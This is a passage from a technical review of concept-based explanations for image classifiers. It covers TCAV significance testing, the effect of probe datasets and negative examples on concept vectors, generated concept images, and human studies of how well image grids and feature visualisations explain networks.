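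where $T_C$ is the real concept's score and *T* a shuffled one. The test compares the real score with the whole spread of meaningless scores, and not just with their average. More shuffles make the p-value more precise, but they don't make a weak concept significant. The drawback is that the test can't detect anything at a layer where every score is 0 or 1, because every shuffled CAV is then as extreme as the real one.

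Pfau and colleagues tried the tests on pairs that should be unrelated, such as textures and the class "great white shark" in GoogLeNet. They also tried a different score, for which they move the activation a fixed distance along the CAV and check whether the class probability rises. Before any correction for multiple tests, the share of significant results for textures and sharks was:

| Test | TCAV score | Score from a fixed step |
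|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with random directions | 80% | 40% |
| Permutation test | 60% | 13% |

The t-test found an effect at every layer for every texture. The permutation test found one in 60% of cases with the ordinary TCAV score, and much of the remaining improvement came from changing the score. These percentages are probably based on only about 15 combinations of texture and layer. Pfau and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows whether GoogLeNet really ignores texture when it recognises sharks, so some of the "false" positives could be real. Still, a test can't help anyone choose between concepts if every result is significant. Readers would learn more from the average score, its spread over new draws of both concept and random images, and the scores of shuffled CAVs than from a t-test result.

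## How the choice of example images changes the explanation

Someone checking whether a network relies on a dalmatian's black spots might collect pictures of "dotted" or "spotted" things. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports TCAV scores for both words on four ImageNet classifiers. For dalmatians, the average score was 0.17 with "dotted" images from a collection of textures and 0.94 with "spotted" images from a search engine. The networks and the dalmatian photographs were the same, but the first score suggests that spots count against a dalmatian and the second that they are strong evidence for one. Drawing more random images would make both averages more precise but would not bring them closer together.

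### One network explained with two image collections

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same network twice, changing only the example images. The network was a ResNet18 trained on Places365 to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. One explanation used ADE20k (19,733 images) and the other used Pascal (10,103 images). Both collections belong to Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

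For TCAV, they chose 32 concepts that were reasonably common and used logistic regression to train one CAV per concept on each collection. They measured how well a CAV recognises its concept by its AUC, which is the chance that a random image with the concept gets a higher value than a random image without it. Guessing would give 50%. These are the results for five randomly chosen concepts and the average of all 32:

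| Concept | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs | AUC on Pascal | AUC on ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.024 | 82.8% | 92.6% |
| Bag | 0.006 | 75.4% | 79.4% |
| Pole | 0.059 | 79.3% | 89.0% |
| Box | 0.086 | 80.1% | 83.0% |
| Ceiling | 0.267 | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| Average of 32 | 0.087 | 88.1% | 92.0% |

The paper's text gives the average similarity as 0.078, but with either value the two CAVs for a concept are about 85 degrees apart. So moving an activation one unit along the ADE20k vector moves it less than a tenth of a unit along the Pascal vector.

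In a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly all pairs of random directions are close to perpendicular. The CAVs come from the last hidden layer, which has 512 dimensions in a ResNet18. The cosine of two random directions in that space averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. An average cosine of 0.08 over 32 pairs is higher than chance would produce, but it is much closer to the 0 expected of unrelated directions than to the 1 of identical ones.

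This matters for TCAV, which counts only the signs of the sensitivities. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, two vectors 85.5 degrees apart would give the same sign only 52.5% of the time. Real gradients aren't random with respect to the concepts, so the signs would probably agree more often than that. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors, not the TCAV scores.

Two vectors can be nearly perpendicular and still both detect the concept. For example, a bed might raise two numbers in the activation by the same amount. If the second number also varies a lot for other reasons in one collection, a classifier relies on the first, and the CAV is (1, 0). If the first number has this extra variation in the other collection, the CAV is (0, 1). The cosine similarity is then zero, although beds have the same effect on the network in both collections. The difference of means would give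 the same direction for both if the other variation had nothing to do with beds. The low similarities may therefore come partly from logistic regression. Repeating the comparison with the difference of means, and with two halves of the same collection, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the pictures.

Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. According to the supplement to the published version, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. A "bed" vector learned from Pascal could easily include features of the sleeping person or animal.

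The paper's most striking example comes from a baseline simpler than TCAV. It uses logistic regression to predict the network's output from each image's human labels, without using the network's activations. The main concepts for the class "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Part of the difference may be vocabulary, since the method can only use concepts labelled in the collection. The choice of collection also affected Network Dissection, which names individual neurons. About half of the 123 neurons that the researchers compared got very different names from the two collections, such as "pool table" from one and "horse" from the other.

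Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation applies only to images like those in the probe dataset. They tested TCAV on a single network, so the size of the effect in other networks is uncertain.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

The same paper raises a second problem. If a network recognises bedrooms by first recognising beds, beds should be easier to learn than bedrooms. To check this, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise the Broden concepts from the features of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They compared the results with how well the scene network recognised its own classes.

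Their measure is average precision. Precision is the share of images flagged as "bed" that contain a bed, and average precision summarises it over all thresholds. Because precision is lower for rare things, they adjusted the Broden concepts and the scene classes to the same frequency, 1 in 365. The median average precision was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a collection of bird photographs, with the frequency set to 1 in 200, it was 2.3% for the birds' attributes and 65.9% for the species.

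IBD, a method that breaks a prediction down into concept vectors, identified the five most important concepts for each of ten scene classes. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door".

It would be tempting to infer that the network doesn't use these concepts. But the numbers are less damning than they look. If *r* is the frequency of a concept, *R* the share of its images that a classifier finds, and *F* the share of other images that it flags by mistake, then

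$$\text{precision} = \frac{rR}{rR + (1 - r)F}$$

With *r* = 1/365, a classifier that finds half of the beds and wrongly flags 1% of the other images has a precision of 12%, compared with 0.3% for guessing. A concept with a low average precision can therefore still be a useful clue.

A class can also be easier to recognise than any of its parts. Suppose a network has five independent clues that an image shows a bathroom, each correct 70% of the time. A majority vote of the five would be correct 84% of the time. Removing the clues would ruin the network's performance, even though each is less reliable than the final answer.

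The comparison also favours the classes, because the whole scene network was trained to recognise them, while the concepts got only a linear classifier on features learned for another purpose. Ramaswamy and colleagues tried features from a network trained on Places365 and found no significant difference, but that network had not been trained to recognise the concepts either. A network might also encode a concept in a way that no linear classifier can detect, as in the example of striped and plain animals at opposite corners of a square.

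Ramaswamy and colleagues call learnability a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation, and recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. The weaker claim, that learnability is necessary, seems right. If a CAV for "screen door" can't pick out screen doors, a high score for it isn't evidence about screen doors. This failure is a reason to discard the CAV, but it doesn't show that the network ignores screen doors.

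### A skin-cancer network and its negative examples

Nicolson and colleagues applied TCAV to a medical network and got plausible scores from CAVs that hardly detected their concepts. They trained a ResNet50 to detect melanoma in the ISIC2019 photographs, where it reached an AUC of 0.91. Their clinical concepts came from derm7pt, a collection in which experts have labelled signs such as streaks and blood vessels as regular, irregular or absent. The researchers labelled three further concepts themselves: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. These have no medical meaning, but a network could learn to rely on them.

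Each concept had 70 images and 30 CAVs, each trained with a different random seed for the negative images. With random images as negatives, the clinical CAVs were only 50% to 65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the negatives were images in which experts had marked the sign as absent. Accuracy was 80% to 90% for concepts such as rulers and dark corners.

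Part of the problem with random negatives may be that some of them show the concept too. If a share *p* of the negatives do, the difference of means becomes

$$(1 - p)(\mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}})$$

on average. The direction is still correct, but the vector is shorter, so chance variation affects it more. The measured accuracy also falls, since even a perfect detector would be "wrong" about those images. With *p* = 40% and equal numbers of positives and negatives, it could reach only 80%.

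The "absent" negatives led to a different problem. The CAV for regular blood vessels was most similar to the CAV for irregular blood vessels, although one would expect the CAVs of opposite concepts to point in different directions. Their cosine similarity was 0.11, while the similarity between the regular-vessel CAV and each of the others was zero or negative. This pattern disappeared with random negatives, and Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared set of negatives caused it.

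If the average activations for "regular", "irregular" and "absent" blood vessels are equally far from each other, the vectors from "absent" to the other two are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5. Both vectors partly represent the presence of visible blood vessels. Testing whether regularity matters would require training a relative CAV on regular against irregular vessels.

With either set of negatives, many of the TCAV scores agreed across layers, and irregular signs had high scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. These scores could easily have convinced a doctor that the network reasons like a human expert. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that neither set of clinical CAVs can produce meaningful scores. Their argument from similarity seems too strong, because two signs that both involve visible blood vessels should be somewhat similar. The low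 accuracy is a better reason to doubt the scores.

The choice of positive examples also affected the CAVs. The CAV for "dark borders" had its largest values at the top of the image, which suggests that most of the borders in the example images were there. When the researchers flipped the example images at random, the CAVs for all three non-medical concepts became more accurate, and their scores were significant in more layers.

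### What a CAV's accuracy leaves out

Reporting how accurately each CAV recognises its concept would have revealed the problem with the clinical CAVs, but it can't reveal whether a CAV recognises a concept by its usual surroundings. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied this second problem in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using 148 kinds of object from Broden.

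Researchers first trained an ordinary classifier for a concept such as "horse". They then collected images without horses that this classifier had misclassified as horses, and used them as the positive examples for a second classifier. The second classifier could recognise horses even though its training images contained none. Across the concepts, the second classifiers had an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first. The two classifiers' CAVs had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

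This shows that a CAV can be fairly accurate without any examples of its concept. The researchers also infer from the similarity of the two CAVs that a significant part of the first classifier's accuracy comes from things that merely tend to accompany the concept. That inference is less certain, because they chose the second set of examples for being on the "horse" side of the first classifier's boundary, so the two vectors were bound to be similar. The images that the classifier mistook for horses might also show cows or other animals that do resemble horses.

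Another of their tests is more direct. They replaced the background of each test image with a random picture that did not contain the concept. They also computed how much of the evidence for a concept came from the part of the image where the object was:

| How the CAV was made | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Share of evidence on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83% | 55% | 16% |
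| Difference of means | 80% | 54% | 14% |
| Fitted to object outlines | 63% | 59% | 23% |
| Fitted to outlines, same weights at every position | 73% | 61% | 23% |

Changing the background removed most of the ordinary CAVs' advantage over guessing. Some of the loss is probably because the images looked unnatural, since no method did better than 61% on them. But the CAVs fitted to outlines lost much less, so the ordinary CAVs must have relied partly on backgrounds.

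The difference of means does no better here than logistic regression, because pastures are more common in pictures of horses than in other pictures. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that averaging worked well with few examples but barely improved with more, since a few pictures of horses on beaches hardly change an average, while a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit them.

These imperfect CAVs were still informative. With a "dog" CAV, TCAV scores averaged about 0.7 for the dog breeds in ImageNet and stayed near 0.5 for most other classes. In several late layers, however, scores were not clearly higher for dogs, and the researchers advise against choosing a layer by accuracy alone.

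### Choosing better examples

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. In their supplement, they measure this resemblance by replacing the network's final layer with a new one, trained on the probe images to reproduce the network's original predictions. For the scene network, the new layer matched 75.7% of those predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. For a bird classifier, it matched 89.3% on bird photographs from the same collection as the training data.

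The original final layer would have reproduced every prediction from the same features, so the shortfall must come from the probe images. They could be too different from the training data or too few. Pascal has about half as many images as ADE20k, so the figures don't measure only how closely each set resembles the training data.

Matching the probe dataset to the training data also has a drawback. If nearly all the beds in the training data are in bedrooms, the same will be true of the probe dataset, and the CAV for "bed" will also represent "bedroom", just as "red" became mixed with "triangle" in the synthetic shapes. Separating the two requires some probe images of beds elsewhere and some of bedrooms without a visible bed, even if such images are rare in the training data.

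Well-chosen negative examples can do much to separate a concept from what usually accompanies it. Wenkmann and Garreau follow the usual practice of drawing negatives at random from the training set, which is simple but lets the CAV include whatever tends to appear with the concept. *ConEx* instead takes them from image regions that show other concepts found for the same class. If the class is "zebra", the negatives for "stripes" might be patches of grass or sky from zebra photographs, so the CAV can't simply mean "zebra photograph". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest adding hard negatives, which are images that a first classifier mistakes for the concept. An empty pasture would be a good one for "horse". As with any relative CAV, though, one for stripes against grass may partly represent the absence of grass.

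Random mistakes in the positive set do less harm than a feature that most of the examples share, such as a pasture. When De Santis and colleagues added 30 random images to 30 examples of "striped" or "steeple", their measure of the concept's contribution rose only slightly. Their concept vector is a difference of means, so unrelated images mainly shorten it, while a shared feature changes its direction. Deliberately altered concept examples can also distort the result.

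### Generated concept images

Text-to-image models can quickly generate examples of almost any concept. De Santis and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 200 images each for concepts such as "pews" and "brass". They used only the concept's name as the prompt, but had to remove errors by hand. For *CoProNN*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) asked an entomologist how to tell five species of wild bee apart and turned the answers into prompts such as "fuzzy dark orange bee". Their method compares a new photograph with the generated images in the network's activation space, without CAVs.

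Chiaburu and colleagues report that this method is competitive with TCAV on easily distinguished animals and can do better on the bees. They judged the methods by whether the listed concepts match the known features of each species, which doesn't show what the network relied on. Some of their prompts also nearly describe the class. For example, "white animal with black stripes" produces something close to a zebra, so the network's response to it is weak evidence of how the network responds to stripes in general.

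Astolfi and colleagues ran the most thorough test, and its results are less encouraging. They took 41 concepts with real example images and generated 200 images of each concept with three models (Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1). They then used the difference of means to compute CAVs from the real and the generated images. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.54 to 0.59, depending on the image model. Individual concepts varied widely, and the similarity for "cloister" was 0.89 with Stable Diffusion but 0.39 with GPT-Image-1.

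Generated images of a concept were also more alike than real ones. This makes their CAVs more stable from one sample to the next, so a stability check would favour the less varied set.

The explanations also changed. For leopards, "leopard print" had an average TCAV score of 0.98 with real images, 0.97 with GPT-Image-1 and 0.50 with Flux. For dalmatians, the size of the contribution from "spotted" was 0.17 with real images and 0.03 or less with generated ones. The average difference in contribution over all concepts was only about 0.04, but many of the contributions were themselves below 0.1.

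Astolfi and colleagues also edited the concept out of the class photographs. The concept's measured contribution fell by 0.031 on average with CAVs built from real images and by 0.013 to 0.016 with CAVs built from generated ones. They take this as evidence that the CAVs from generated images miss part of the concept, although many of the contributions measured with those CAVs were already smaller before the edit and had less room to fall.

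The study uses real images as the standard, and the scores for "dotted" and "spotted" show how much results from real images can differ. Comparing two real sets for each concept would show whether generated images are a worse substitute than a second set of real images. The networks included ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional design that borrows ideas from transformers, but no vision transformers or models trained on captions.

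For now, generated images seem useful for trying out ideas, but not for replacing real examples. Better prompts might help. For objects, Astolfi and colleagues asked for a realistic photo of the concept "in its natural setting", which would put most beds in bedrooms. An image model could also draw beds in fields and on beaches. Such images are hard to find in a photo collection, and they are the examples needed to train a CAV that separates the bed from the room.

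## What people understand from concepts and image grids

Good example images make a CAV more accurate, but readers must also draw the right conclusion from a concept-based explanation. In some experiments, people judge whether the pictures in a grid belong together or name what they show. In others, people predict what the network will do. They usually do very well at seeing that pictures belong together and much worse at predicting the network's behavior, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

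### Whether the pictures belong together

Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six images and asked them to find the one that was conceptually different from the rest. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. Fifteen questions used concepts from ACE, and 15 used human-labeled concepts from Broden. Participants answered 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the Broden questions correctly, so the test was too easy to show which concepts are more coherent.

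In another questionnaire, 30 people saw four patches of an ACE concept next to four random patches from the same class, each with its source photograph. They chose the ACE concept as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Someone could get the same results without a network by cutting up photographs of zebras by hand and grouping the pieces of striped hide. People would easily spot a piece of grass among them, and would find the hide more meaningful than a random mixture, even if the classifier ignored stripes completely. ACE also makes its grids tidier by discarding the patches furthest from each cluster's centre. The results are good evidence that ACE produces tidy grids, but not that the network uses what the grids show.

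### Telling one concept from another

Grobrügge and colleagues set a harder task in their comparison of HU-MCD, MCD and ACE. Participants saw a new photograph with one region highlighted, together with grids for five concepts from the same class, and had to say which concept the region belonged to. The 41 participants each answered five questions per method, for a total of 205 answers per method. They also marked the concepts they could recognise and described them in one or two words. The researchers measured the similarity of these descriptions using lists of numbers that represent word meanings.

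| Method | Region matched correctly | Concepts people recognised | Recognised and described uniquely | Similarity of descriptions, same concept | Similarity of descriptions, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | 61% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| ACE | 43% | 46% | 38% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| MCD | 31% | 50% | 38% | 0.41 | 0.38 |

A single random choice would be correct 20% of the time, but participants could choose up to three concepts, so guessing would do better than 20% if any correct pick counted. The researchers also excluded people who scored below 20%, which raises all the averages a little.

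ACE scored 99% in its own test and 43% here. The networks were different, but the tasks probably explain most of the gap. Finding an odd image requires only that a concept's pictures resemble each other. Matching a region to one of five grids also requires the grids to differ, and concepts from one class are often similar, like the three kinds of sea that ACE found. The problem is clearer in MCD's results, where people recognised half of the concepts but described different concepts in almost the same terms.

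HU-MCD's large lead may be partly due to how its concepts are presented. Its regions follow the outlines of objects and parts, while MCD's original regions are coarse blocks that can cut across them. An outlined wing is easier to match with other wings, whether or not the network represents wings separately. As in ACE's tests, participants did not have to predict anything about the classifier.

### Agreeing on a name

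Participants in the ACE study chose the more meaningful set of patches and then described it in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym (55% in the figure caption), and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one concept, 19 of the 30 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

Ghorbani and colleagues take this as evidence of consistent meanings, and the agreement is fairly good for a question with no list of options. But the two groups of participants would make different predictions from the same grid, because a network that responds to faces will behave differently from one that responds to whole people when an image shows someone from behind. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the participants were right, since everyone could say "stripes" about a direction that represents high contrast.

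An algorithm can also supply the names. Benou and Riklin Raviv asked 32 unpaid volunteers to compare their method's names for sparse autoencoder directions with those from an older method, CLIP-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect compares a direction's responses with descriptions of whole images, so it may give the name "car" to a direction that responds only to licence plates. The new method compares responses and descriptions at each position in the image. For each of 15 directions that the two methods named differently, volunteers saw five images with the active regions highlighted and chose among the two names, a random name and "none of the above". They preferred the new method's names, but the paper reports this result only as a chart. Since the survey covered only directions on which the methods disagreed, it shows which method is better in those cases but not how often either is right.

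Benou and Riklin Raviv also ran a check without volunteers. They treated human-drawn outlines of 40 object parts as if they were the responses of perfect detectors, then used the new method and CLIP-Dissect to name each part from a list of 51 labels. The new method named 18 parts correctly, and CLIP-Dissect named 15. The new method gave eight parts the name of the whole object, and CLIP-Dissect did this for eleven. The new method did better, but it still misnamed more than half of the parts under ideal conditions.

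The volunteers also judged the links between whole-image concepts and regional ones. They saw the name of an object, such as "burrito", and three images with a region highlighted, and decided whether each region was a valid part of the object. They rated the learned links higher than links based on how often two directions were active together. The survey included only ten links from each method, and the two sets involved different objects. The instructions also counted the entire object as a valid region, so a direction that responds to whole burritos would be accepted as a part of a burrito.

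### Predicting the network's output

An explanation of a classifier should help people predict what it will do. Kim and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can do this, using the networks they had trained on photographs with captions. They asked 50 people whether the photograph or the caption mattered more to a network. Each person did six tasks about one network, covering three classes and two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they looked at four images with their saliency maps, rated the importance of the photograph and the caption from 1 to 10, and rated their own confidence.

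People using the maps chose the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map led people to the correct answer, the other kind did not.

The TCAV scores for the same networks were higher for the photograph than for the caption where they should have been. But Kim and colleagues read those scores themselves and never showed them to the participants. People could easily pick the larger of two scores, but they might misunderstand what the scores mean, for example by taking 0.9 to mean that a concept supplies 90% of the evidence. The experiment shows that saliency maps failed at this task, but it doesn't measure how much better people would have done with TCAV.

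Ramaswamy and colleagues showed people concepts as lists of words with weights, not as TCAV scores or image grids. Their study builds on HIVE, an earlier framework for testing visual explanations on people. The score of a class is the sum of the weights of the concepts present. One explanation of the class "bedroom" used 37 concepts, with weights such as +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and −0.1 for a flower.

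The researchers divided 125 people into four groups. Three of the groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten photographs, people in these groups ticked the concepts they could see. The screen then showed the resulting scores for four classes, and people chose the class they thought the network had predicted. The fourth group saw no concepts, and was instead shown ten example images that the network had assigned to each class.

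| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people ticked | Correct class | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Ten example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Random guessing among four classes would give 25% accuracy, so every explanation may have helped, although people can also guess the classifier's output by recognizing the scene, such as a bedroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offer little or no advantage over examples. The data are too noisy for a firm conclusion, because individual results varied widely, with standard deviations between 22 and 30 percentage points. If each group had about 31 people, the standard error of the difference between 8 concepts and the examples is about 7 points. The observed difference of 4.8 points is therefore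 compatible both with no advantage and with one of more than 15 points.

The figures for concepts and examples also measure different things. For the concept groups, the "correct class" column records whether the class with the highest score, given the concepts people ticked, matched the network's prediction. People didn't choose the class themselves. The researchers used only photographs for which correct ticks would always lead to the predicted class, so the whole shortfall of about 35% comes from concepts that people missed or ticked by mistake. An explanation can therefore be correct and still fail when someone has to apply it to a photograph. The result doesn't show how well people understand the weights.

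The ten example images are a simple image grid for a class, without concepts. They took the least time and may have worked about as well. Anyone who proposes a more elaborate explanation should compare it with a grid like this.

### How many concepts people can use

People recognised fewer of the concepts in a photograph as the list grew, and they spent less time on each. The median time works out at 2.2 seconds per concept with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. Yet the longer lists hardly affected the share of correct classes. This makes sense if the added concepts mostly have small weights. For example, missing a flower changes the bedroom score by 0.1, while missing the bed changes it by 4.2.

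Ramaswamy and colleagues then asked people how many concepts they preferred in an explanation, and showed them how often explanations of each length matched the network. 12% chose 4 concepts, 28% chose 8, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. The paper recommends an upper limit of 32, but nearly three quarters of the participants preferred 16 or fewer.

The limit applies to lists that people have to check item by item. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers note that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list if it were more accurate. Ranked image grids may also be different, since a reader can stop after the first few. Even so, the results are evidence against giving people the full output of a sparse autoencoder with thousands of directions, or a list of all 1,197 concepts in Broden.

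### Predicting what a channel responds to

A grid of example images often describes a single channel. We can test the grid by asking people to use it to predict which new images will activate that channel. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this with GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and, on the other side of the screen, nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

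The researchers mainly wanted to evaluate synthetic images, which an algorithm makes by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the channel responds strongly. Supporters of these images argue that they isolate what the channel detects, whereas a photograph also contains everything else in the scene. The researchers included ordinary photographs only as a baseline. In an experiment with ten people, accuracy was 92% with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to the 50% expected from guessing with no reference images. People were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster than with synthetic images.

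In a further experiment, 23 people were 91% accurate with photographs and 72% accurate with synthetic images. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. Picking channels at random or choosing ones that looked especially easy to interpret made little difference. The number of images mattered more, and accuracy was only 73% when people saw a single strongly activating photograph. Adding more examples and including the least activating images both tended to help, which supports showing a grid instead of a single prototype.

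#### Which part of the image matters

Recognising that a channel responds to pictures of dogs is easier than knowing whether it responds to the eyes, the fur or the whole face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this more specific understanding in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. They placed the square where it reduced the channel's response most in one copy and least in the other. People had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

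The researchers recruited 323 people online and compared five conditions, with 50 people in each after quality checks. Without reference images, people were right 60% of the time, probably because a square over the main object usually does more damage than one over the background. Synthetic images raised this to 67%. Accuracy was between 66% and 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch.

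Seeing nine example images raised people's accuracy by only about seven percentage points over seeing the test photograph alone. The square covered a fixed area, and some cases may have had no obvious answer, so 100% wasn't a realistic target. Still, the result was far below the 92% in the earlier experiment. People can use a grid to find more images of the same kind without knowing which shared feature the network responds to.

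#### Less extreme images

Borowski and colleagues tested people on new photographs from the extremes of a channel's responses to find out how well they could do at best. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used less extreme test photographs. They kept the strongest and weakest images as references, but took the strongly activating test photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of responses and chose weakly activating ones that were correspondingly less extreme.

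Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile for both networks the researchers tested this way, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance. A channel that people understood well in the easy version could become hard to predict, while accuracy could hold up better for a channel where it had started lower. The researchers also checked whether the less extreme images might represent a separate kind of behaviour, which would have made the test unfair. They found that the responses tapered off smoothly, with no second peak.

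People seem to learn a lot from the top nine images about the next few, and much less about the rest, as we would expect from the earlier examples of red cars and biased squares. This matters for anyone who relies on top examples, because a network processes far more images with moderate responses than with extreme ones, and the moderate responses also affect its predictions.

#### Working by elimination

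Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-photograph task. They replaced the strongest reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what a channel detects, so people should have been right half of the time. They were right 60.0% of the time with ResNet-50 channels (62 people) and 53.6% of the time with channels of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 people). People could still see the weakest images and use them to rule out one of the photographs. For example, if all the weakest images show corn, the photograph of corn is probably the wrong answer.

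In the 2023 study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32, and conclude that the ranking reverses. The reversal depends on the method of correction. If we instead divide each remainder by the distance from its baseline to 100%, ResNet-50 gets 57.5% and ViT-B/32 gets 56.9%, which is practically a tie. With either method, the original three-point difference is no longer a reason to think ResNet-50 is easier to understand.

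The earlier results still have value even if people answered by elimination, because what a channel doesn't respond to is information about it. This is a reason to show weak examples. But some of the 92% in the GoogLeNet experiment may come from elimination, because the control group saw no reference images.

### Whether newer networks are easier to read

Larger networks could be easier to understand if they had room to give each concept its own channel. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this on nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million weights, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people judged a total of 767 channels or similar units, with 30 people judging each one.

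With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and they did no better with the newer networks than with GoogLeNet, from almost a decade earlier. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people's understanding of them did not rise with it. People also did better with photographs than with synthetic images for all seven convolutional networks. No synthetic images were made for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method for making them.

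Colin and colleagues updated the comparison with six vision transformers. Two were trained on class labels, and the other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large datasets and used as a basis for many tasks. The study used directions from sparse autoencoders instead of single channels, because one channel often responds to several unrelated things. People saw nine strongly activating images with heatmaps and one synthetic image, then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the direction to be active, instead of choosing between two photographs. In a separate task, they described the direction in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

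The analysis covers 377 people and about 13,400 answers. These are the median scores for location and the scores for agreement and confidence:

| Model | Learned from | Location score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
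| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the label-trained model of the same size. On location, DINOv3 and CLIP scored about the same as the smaller ViT-S. People understood a model better when its directions were active in small, concentrated regions and when it grouped broad categories of things as people do. Scores didn't correlate with performance on other tasks. With only six models, such correlations are suggestive at best.

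The location score compares the clicked pixel with the rest of the heatmap. Let *p* be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value below the average. Then

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the table shows it multiplied by 100. If 80% of the pixels are below average, a click that beats 90% of them scores 0.75. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but completely random clicks would average $0.75 - 0.5p_\mu$, which is 0.35 here. The baseline is lower for concentrated directions, so the scoring works against the finding that people locate these more easily. Real guesses aren't random, however. Someone who has learned nothing from the grid will probably click on the main object, and that could earn a good score on photographs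 from ImageNet.

People were most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest scores for location and agreement. Together with the saliency experiment, this suggests that good-looking pictures can make people confident without helping them understand, so we shouldn't accept a grid just because viewers feel sure of what it shows.

### Automated judges

Human studies are expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet with their method would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They published their participants' answers partly so that others could develop automatic substitutes. Colin and colleagues describe a later substitute that replaces the human judge with a measure of how similar two images look, and its results correlate with the human ones.

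Colin and colleagues check automatically whether a person's description fits a direction. They crop the most active region from each of the nine images, use CLIP to turn the crops and the description into lists of numbers, and average the cosine similarity between the description and each crop. The averages for the six models tested ranged from 0.253 to 0.274, compared with 0.19 for mismatched descriptions. CLIP is also one of the models tested, so the scores could be biased towards its own directions, but repeating the check with six other models of the same type as CLIP gave broadly similar results.

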